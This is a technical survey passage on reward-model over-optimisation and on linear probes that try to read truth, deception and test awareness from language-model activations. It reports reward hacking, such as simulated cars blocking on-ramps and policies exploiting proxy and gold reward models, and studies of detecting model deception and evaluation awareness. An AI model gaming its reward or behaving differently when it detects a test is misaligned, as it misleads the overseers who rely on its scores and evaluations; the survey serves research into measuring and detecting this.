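This result depends on large errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the target is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000. When the target contributes 3, the error only has to exceed 17, which is 1.6 times as likely, but a target value of 3 is about 90 times less likely than a value near 0. Nearly all candidates that score above 20 therefore do so because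 of error alone. The expected target value is about 0.15 for candidates above 20 and about 0.03 for those above 100. A longer search raises the proxy without limit, while the expected target falls back to the average of the pool.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" and prove that it occurs when the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the expected target instead grows without limit, provided the target has no upper bound.

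They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability / original probability)

In the example above, the original model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new model that does so in 1% of its outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score of its outputs by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The penalty can therefore be almost zero even though the model gains nothing on the target. The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

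Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated text looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results suggest that the error in both models is light-tailed. They do not show that the error is independent of quality, and the researchers think it probably is not.

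### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four variants distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional variant arises from selecting on a noisy proxy. The extremal variant is a failure of extrapolation. For instance, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths in a reward model's training data, but not beyond that range.

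In the causal variant, the proxy and target are correlated, but the correlation breaks down when something acts to raise the proxy. Informative answers tend to be long, so someone who picks the longest of 100 ordinary answers will probably get an informative one. But a system trained to write long answers can pad them instead. An answer of a given length then contains less information than before (a concept shift), so the slope relating length to information in ordinary answers is no longer correct. Padding can remove the benefit of selecting long answers altogether, whereas light-tailed noise would only reduce it.

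In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, a system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

### The experiments of 2022

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one that people preferred. The model that writes the answers is called the policy. Developers can use the reward model's scores in best-of-n selection, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, or in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

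Measuring the effect on real human preferences would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

At first the gold score rose, and later it fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the change in gold score closely followed

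best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. For best-of-n, the divergence is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (made-up values). The gold score then peaks at d = 2, with about 150 candidates, and the whole gain is gone at d = 4. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million candidates, so best-of-n over-optimises slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

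Independent normal error can't explain the decline. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the target rises almost in proportion to d, so β would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower initial slope partly to regressional error, and most of the decline to extremal failures, where optimised answers no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their training settings.

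The gold model is itself a proxy for people, and these curves do not show its errors. In later experiments with a similar design, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that enough optimisation could exploit the gold model too.

### What later tests found

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for the formula's logarithmic term.

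Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences and had them score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others the proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, and the original policy was best. Their method for finding the best n must be calibrated on a sample of answers with gold scores, so it still requires some measurements of the target that the proxy replaced.

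They also present a theorem that, as the number of candidates grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers have a true value of 1 if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value is then 0.49 for one candidate, 0.90 for ten, 0.10 for 1,000 and nearly 1 for 100,000, so it turns twice. There is a single peak if the average true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. That assumption seems plausible for many reward models, but a developer who stops at the first peak is relying on it.

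*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeats the 2022 design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The study varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for up to 8,192 candidates. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), but growth proportional to the data fitted far worse (0.571).

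Aouad and colleagues derive this pattern from a model in which each answer's true reward is an independent normal draw. With a standard deviation of σ, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term explains why gains grow with the square root of the divergence, and the second is a ceiling set by the data. The theory does not explain why the gold score falls, though. Its lower bound uses a perfectly calibrated proxy, whose score equals the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy further never reduces the expected true reward. A decline therefore requires a proxy that is miscalibrated on the answers that optimisation selects. The experiments also reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train new policies.

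### Reward hacking as a lost correlation

Reward hacking usually means scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the target. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

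"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise it, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition is lenient. On the 2022 best-of-n curve, a policy past the peak has already lost true reward to over-optimisation, but it counts as reward hacking only beyond twice the peak distance, where it becomes worse than the original policy.

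To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a different measure of distance:

χ² = average of (new probability / original probability − 1)

The average is again taken over the new policy's behaviour, and the probabilities come from its occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. This matters when small changes accumulate. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time may look almost unchanged at every step and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

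If gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The researchers therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²) × √χ². This closes the loophole in the KL penalty, at least if the proxy has a finite variance. In the heavy-tailed example, replacing a rare error above 1,000 with a rarer one above a million reduces the KL divergence almost to zero but raises √χ² from about 300 to 10,000.

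Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulators. The table gives the median true reward for three of them, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
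| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in every environment. In traffic and glucose control it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and staying close to the reference policy can't supply that information.

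### How far the guarantee reaches

The example with 1,000 candidates shows how conservative the guarantee is. The correlation there is 0.71, and for best-of-n selection χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table compares the inequality's guaranteed gain in the target with the actual gain when target and error are both normal.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed target gain | Actual target gain |
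|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.29 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | −17.8 | 2.29 |

A developer who used the penalised score to choose n would stop at four candidates and miss more than two thirds of the available gain. With 13 or more candidates, the inequality no longer rules out a loss. Even with a correlation of 0.95, it would rule out a loss only up to about 140 candidates.

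The penalty is so strict because a correlation gives little information about where the errors are. They may be spread evenly, as in the normal case, or concentrated in the outputs that optimisation favours. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme version of this argument. Under its definition of a proxy, any misspecification, however small, allows a proxy that is catastrophic to optimise. The proof constructs a proxy that is wrong only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. The paper describes this proxy as not natural, and predicts that natural proxies that meet a strong standard will be much better.

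Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and train the policy against it. This gives a tighter lower bound:

target gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For two candidates, the new bound guarantees 0.31 instead of 0.22. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the new one doesn't certify any policy that the old one didn't. In the paper's tests, the new method did better than the older one on worst-case reward and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it optimises worst-case reward.

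Both guarantees also depend on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the developer can't know without some true rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty strength in the older method's tests was chosen using the true reward. Neither guarantee covers situations that the reference policy never reaches. Policies trained with the older method still entered some of these situations because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training, and training it more reduced the problem.

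The penalty therefore limits optimisation without making the proxy more accurate, which can still be worthwhile. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that sufficiently capable systems tend to cause catastrophes when they pursue a fixed objective about outcomes, and that limiting their capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. But the right amount depends on how the proxy fails, which the developer doesn't know.

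### Relabelling the optimised outputs

New labels can correct the proxy itself. In iterated training, developers collect preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, while going from three to four would add only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

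*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and most methods gained little after the third. Training the proxies on preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than training them only on the latest. Starting each round from the original policy was most robust, because policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover.

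Every design still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds. The labels in each round describe the previous policy's answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate as soon as the new policy's answers begin to differ.

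## Reading internal states with linear probes

Judge models and reward models work from a system's outputs, where a convincing lie can look just like an honest answer. Researchers therefore also look for signs of deception in the network's activations, usually with a linear probe, which turns thousands of activations into a single score. Many probes predict their labels very accurately, but establishing what they have detected is much harder.

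### How to make a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of one), every layer produces a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers. To make a probe for truth, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Collect sentences labelled true or false.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the activations, h, at one layer, often for the last token.
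3. Fit a direction w, which has one weight for each activation, and a threshold b.
4. Score a new sentence by w·h + b, and classify it as true if the score is positive.

Logistic regression models the probability that a sentence is true as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), and fits w and b to make the known labels as likely as possible. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

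The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is t + c, where t is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and c depends on the topic. The second is c alone. If topics are equally common among true and false sentences, only the first activation differs on average between them, so the mean difference is (2, 0). If c is normally distributed with variance 4, this direction classifies 69% of sentences correctly. The direction (1, −1) subtracts c, leaving only t, so it classifies every sentence correctly. An accurate probe can therefore give a large weight to an activation that carries no information about truth by itself.

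Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance of activations within a class, and λ is a regularization constant, as in ridge regression. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one corrects more fully for variation such as topic. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and positive sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

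### Two proxies for one state

A deception probe uses activations and labels as proxies for the model's state, which nobody observes directly. The labels may record only that a prompt told the model to lie. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples measures only how well the activations predict the labels.

Judging probes by how well they match the labels can lead researchers to prefer the wrong one. Suppose 500 prompts tell a model to lie and are labeled deceptive, and 500 tell it to be honest and are labeled honest, but in 100 of the first group the model is only playing a role. If role-play doesn't count as deception, a perfect deception detector agrees with 90% of the labels, while a probe that detects the instruction to lie agrees with 100%.

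Labelling sentences as true or false avoids questions about intent, but the labels reflect what the researchers believe, and the model may have learned something else. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can change what a model treats as true. Contradictory answers that a model gives in different contexts may therefore both be honest.

### Many directions fit equally well

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer. Fitting a probe that reproduces the labels of 300 examples means solving 300 equations in 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the threshold). Unless the examples are linearly dependent, a solution exists for any labels, including random ones, and the solutions form a space of 3,797 dimensions. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the labelled property.

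The fitting method determines which of these solutions the probe uses. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression with a vanishing penalty tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction is a sensible choice for prediction, but this doesn't show that the network stores the property along it.

Testing a probe on held-out examples rules out solutions that fit the training data by chance, but not directions based on a feature that accompanies the label in both the training and held-out data, such as topic, style or length. If false sentences are also longer, the probe may put part of its weight on length, as collinear regressions did with redundant proxies.

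This can be serious for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary users' prompts as examples of normal use. The two groups matched in length but differed in format. She then rewrote users' prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. She also trained a second probe on data in which both classes contained both formats. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

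| Prompts | Usual training | Both formats in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogues from a test set | 0% | 100% |
| Users' prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had evidently learned the format. Rewriting users' prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect on it, so it was not responding to formal language in general.

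It is less clear what the second probe learned. All the rewritten prompts came from one language model, and all the informal tests, in both the training and evaluation data, came from one collection of dialogues. A probe that recognised these sources would have done just as well. The first line of a dialogue also contains little evidence that a model is being tested.

Matched pairs of prompts remove more of the unwanted differences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs that share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests either a test or normal use. Features common to both prompts cancel out, but the difference in wording remains, so the direction may still represent words like "benchmark" rather than a conclusion about whether the prompt is a test.

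### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that seemed to avoid the problem with labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is based on the idea that a model's representation of truth should be logically consistent, and that few other features would be. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", which removes the obvious difference between the two endings.

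CCS then fits a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". It minimises the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalizes it for giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The answer comes from the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the first case. Swapping true and false doesn't change the loss, so the researchers chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

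Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after correcting for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the most promising result, because it suggested that a probe could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

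Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also satisfy the consistency test. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by setting p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 if the feature is present, and the other way round if it isn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero.

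A second theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions. This leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, and also the second term if it is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. With that correction, for every probe that CCS might find and any pattern of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

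These proofs allow any function of the question, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can express only some of them. The researchers therefore tested whether CCS finds other features in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran several methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes and the probes based on principal components instead identified the added word perfectly.

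In a more realistic version, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompts described only Alice's general position, which affected her answers about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her opinion.

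The added features were artificially strong, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only after Alice repeated her opinion several times. But the tests still undermine the original argument that consistency identifies knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also cite another researcher's analysis, which found that taking the first principal component of the differences within each pair works about 97–98% as well as CCS. Most of the method's performance therefore seems to come from using pairs, with little added by the consistency loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the remaining assumption that, once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature is knowledge.

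### Separating the probe from the network

If a probe predicts a property on held-out data, the property can be decoded from the activations. But the network may not represent the property, in the sense of having computed it, because the probe may do the computation itself. Activations that preserve the whole input contain all the information needed to compute any property of that input, and a powerful enough probe could learn to compute it.

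*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The paper's main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, to each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

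They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The non-linear probes have one hidden layer between the activations and the output.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is no better than the linear one at the real task, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0), probably because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

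Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, which it can do because the activations identify the words so well. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method with 74.5% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective method tested, but another test in the same paper found the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unrealistic. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

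Researchers still use control tasks, but they choose how to randomise the labels based on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early steps lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the step. The control shuffles labels only among activations from the same step. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect more than which step an activation came from.

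A selective linear probe may still do the last part of the computation. In a string of brackets, the nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If a network stores both counts, a linear probe can calculate the exact depth by subtracting one from the other, even if the network never computed it.

### Erasing a direction

Whether the network uses a property is a separate question. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the approach of Elazar and colleagues, who located a property with a linear probe, removed it from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. To remove a single direction w of length 1, one replaces h with

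h − (w·h)w

The w·h part of the score is then zero for every input, and the network continues from the altered activations.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether small networks that predict the next bracket use the nesting depth a probe can read from them. In the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the link through which the network looks up the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. Other interventions suggested that depth helps to direct this lookup, so the network may use depth after all.

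A small drop in a network's accuracy after removing a probe's direction is hard to interpret, because the information may survive elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and is unaffected if it uses the second. Since y is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the network needs it.

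Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe after each removal. In 58 of 60 runs on small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original. The check requires one extra fit. Without it, the result for nesting depth shows only that the network doesn't need those particular directions.

To remove more of the information, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a fixed limit. Removing many directions damages a network whatever they represent, so he also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. The table shows how much of their above-chance accuracy the networks lost, averaged over four runs. Each layer has 128 activations. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Mamba is a design that reads text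 differently from a transformer.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | about 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | about 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

Removing a single direction had lowered accuracy on parity by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the networks hardly used it. In the last row, the accuracy loss could overstate how much the network uses the removed directions, because removing as many random directions also destroys most of the accuracy. The Mamba figure is an average over runs that differed greatly. In one run, linear probes fell to chance after 23 removals but the network still solved the task, possibly because it kept the information in a non-linear form, which this method does not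 remove.

Larger networks are harder to test, and most leading language models are far larger than the pretrained models tested here, which have 130 and 160 million parameters. In these models, removing the probed directions eliminated 89% and 71% of above-chance accuracy on parity, while removing random directions eliminated 1–2%. But across two tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance accuracy within the limit of 256 directions.

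*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes everything else), and combines the scores with a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, so doing nothing rates poorly despite being perfectly selective. Completeness and selectivity tend to conflict. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention may cause more collateral damage, and a change in behaviour could then come from the intended change or from the damage.

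Another approach breaks the probe's direction into smaller parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing the features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers, while removing features in only the probe's group changed 6% and removing random features changed 1%.

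The first figure is partly due to the researchers choosing those features for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they chose the features using half the data and tested them on the other half (12% compared with 8.5%). A fairer comparison is between two groups of features selected only by their relation to the probe. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe's direction changed 6% of answers, while removing the 16 that contributed most to its scores changed 18%. So a feature's weight in the probe seems to be a poor guide to its influence on the model, though this is one small study of one probe.

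*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a network contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next word. Removing parts that contribute only to the next word nearly always changed that word but barely changed the score. Removing parts that contribute only to the score lowered it for most concepts. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the score and the next word depend more on shared parts.

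### Adding a direction

The reverse test, called steering, adds a multiple of w to the activations. If adding a truth direction makes a model give more true answers, the direction evidently affects its behaviour. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction also changes behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

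The best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. The example with two activations suggests why. Going from a false sentence to a true one on the same topic changes only the first activation. The probe's direction is (1, −1) because subtracting the second activation, which records the topic, makes the reading more accurate. Adding that direction therefore raises the first activation but also lowers the second.

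For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two did 27–56% better. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kinds of text for probing and steering. A probe can therefore steer poorly even if it has detected the right property, and good steering may depend on which texts were used.

The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for intervening. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that probes work best once a concept has become fully separable, while steering usually works best earlier, before the network's next token is determined, though in one model it worked best late. In Jiang's 160-million-parameter model, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

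Successful steering doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but through a normally dormant pathway. Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) approximate the effect of adding a small vector v as Jv, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each activation. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v + u has the same effect as v. However, J changes from prompt to prompt, and the argument is exact only if u has no effect for any prompt.

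Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors on two models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to how a classifier scored the outputs. Two sentiment vectors from different methods pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the classifier scored their outputs similarly. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that many directions are equivalent. The similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

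Even convincing causal evidence would apply only to the property that the labels record. Suppose a probe separates prompts that tell a model to lie from prompts that tell it to be honest, and erasing the probe's direction makes the model answer truthfully. This would show that the model uses the direction when it follows an instruction to lie, but it might use the same direction to play a dishonest character. In the test by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the shared features did not even make the answers more accurate. Removing 16 of them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", whether or not the statements were true.

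## How probes behave on data unlike their training data

A probe that relies on the format or topic of its training examples is likely to fail on a dataset where that feature no longer correlates with the label. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well truth probes transfer to other datasets, and more recently they have done the same for deception probes.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

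Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's early truth probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts, a topic missing from the training data. It classified 81–83% of them correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing.

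Adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little. New probes trained on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies still classified only 53–60% of the negated facts correctly.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests why a probe might do worse than chance. Ordinary statements about which country a city is in link closely associated things, such as Paris and France, when they are true, but negated statements do so when they are false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B still gives France the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false.

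Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the statement names two closely associated things and −2 if it doesn't. Among ordinary statements, the difference between the average activations for true and false is (2, 4). The statement "Paris is not in Japan" is true and has activations (1, −2), so its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2), or −6, and the probe calls it false. It gets every other negated statement wrong too. If half the training statements are negated, the association averages out, the difference becomes (2, 0), and the probe is always right. (The two activations are perfectly collinear in the ordinary statements, so the failure is another case of collinearity shift.)

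The experiments partly followed this pattern. Training probes on statements about cities and their negations improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes also transferred better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance where truth and probability conflict, so the models seem to represent something about truth besides plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

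A year later, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported a classifier that overcame the problem with negation. It correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Asking a model to deceive is an easy way to get examples of deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) presented each simple fact twice, once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts, from the activations at each token, which prompt preceded the fact. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so the probe had to classify fragments such as "The blue whale is the" without the word that completes the claim.

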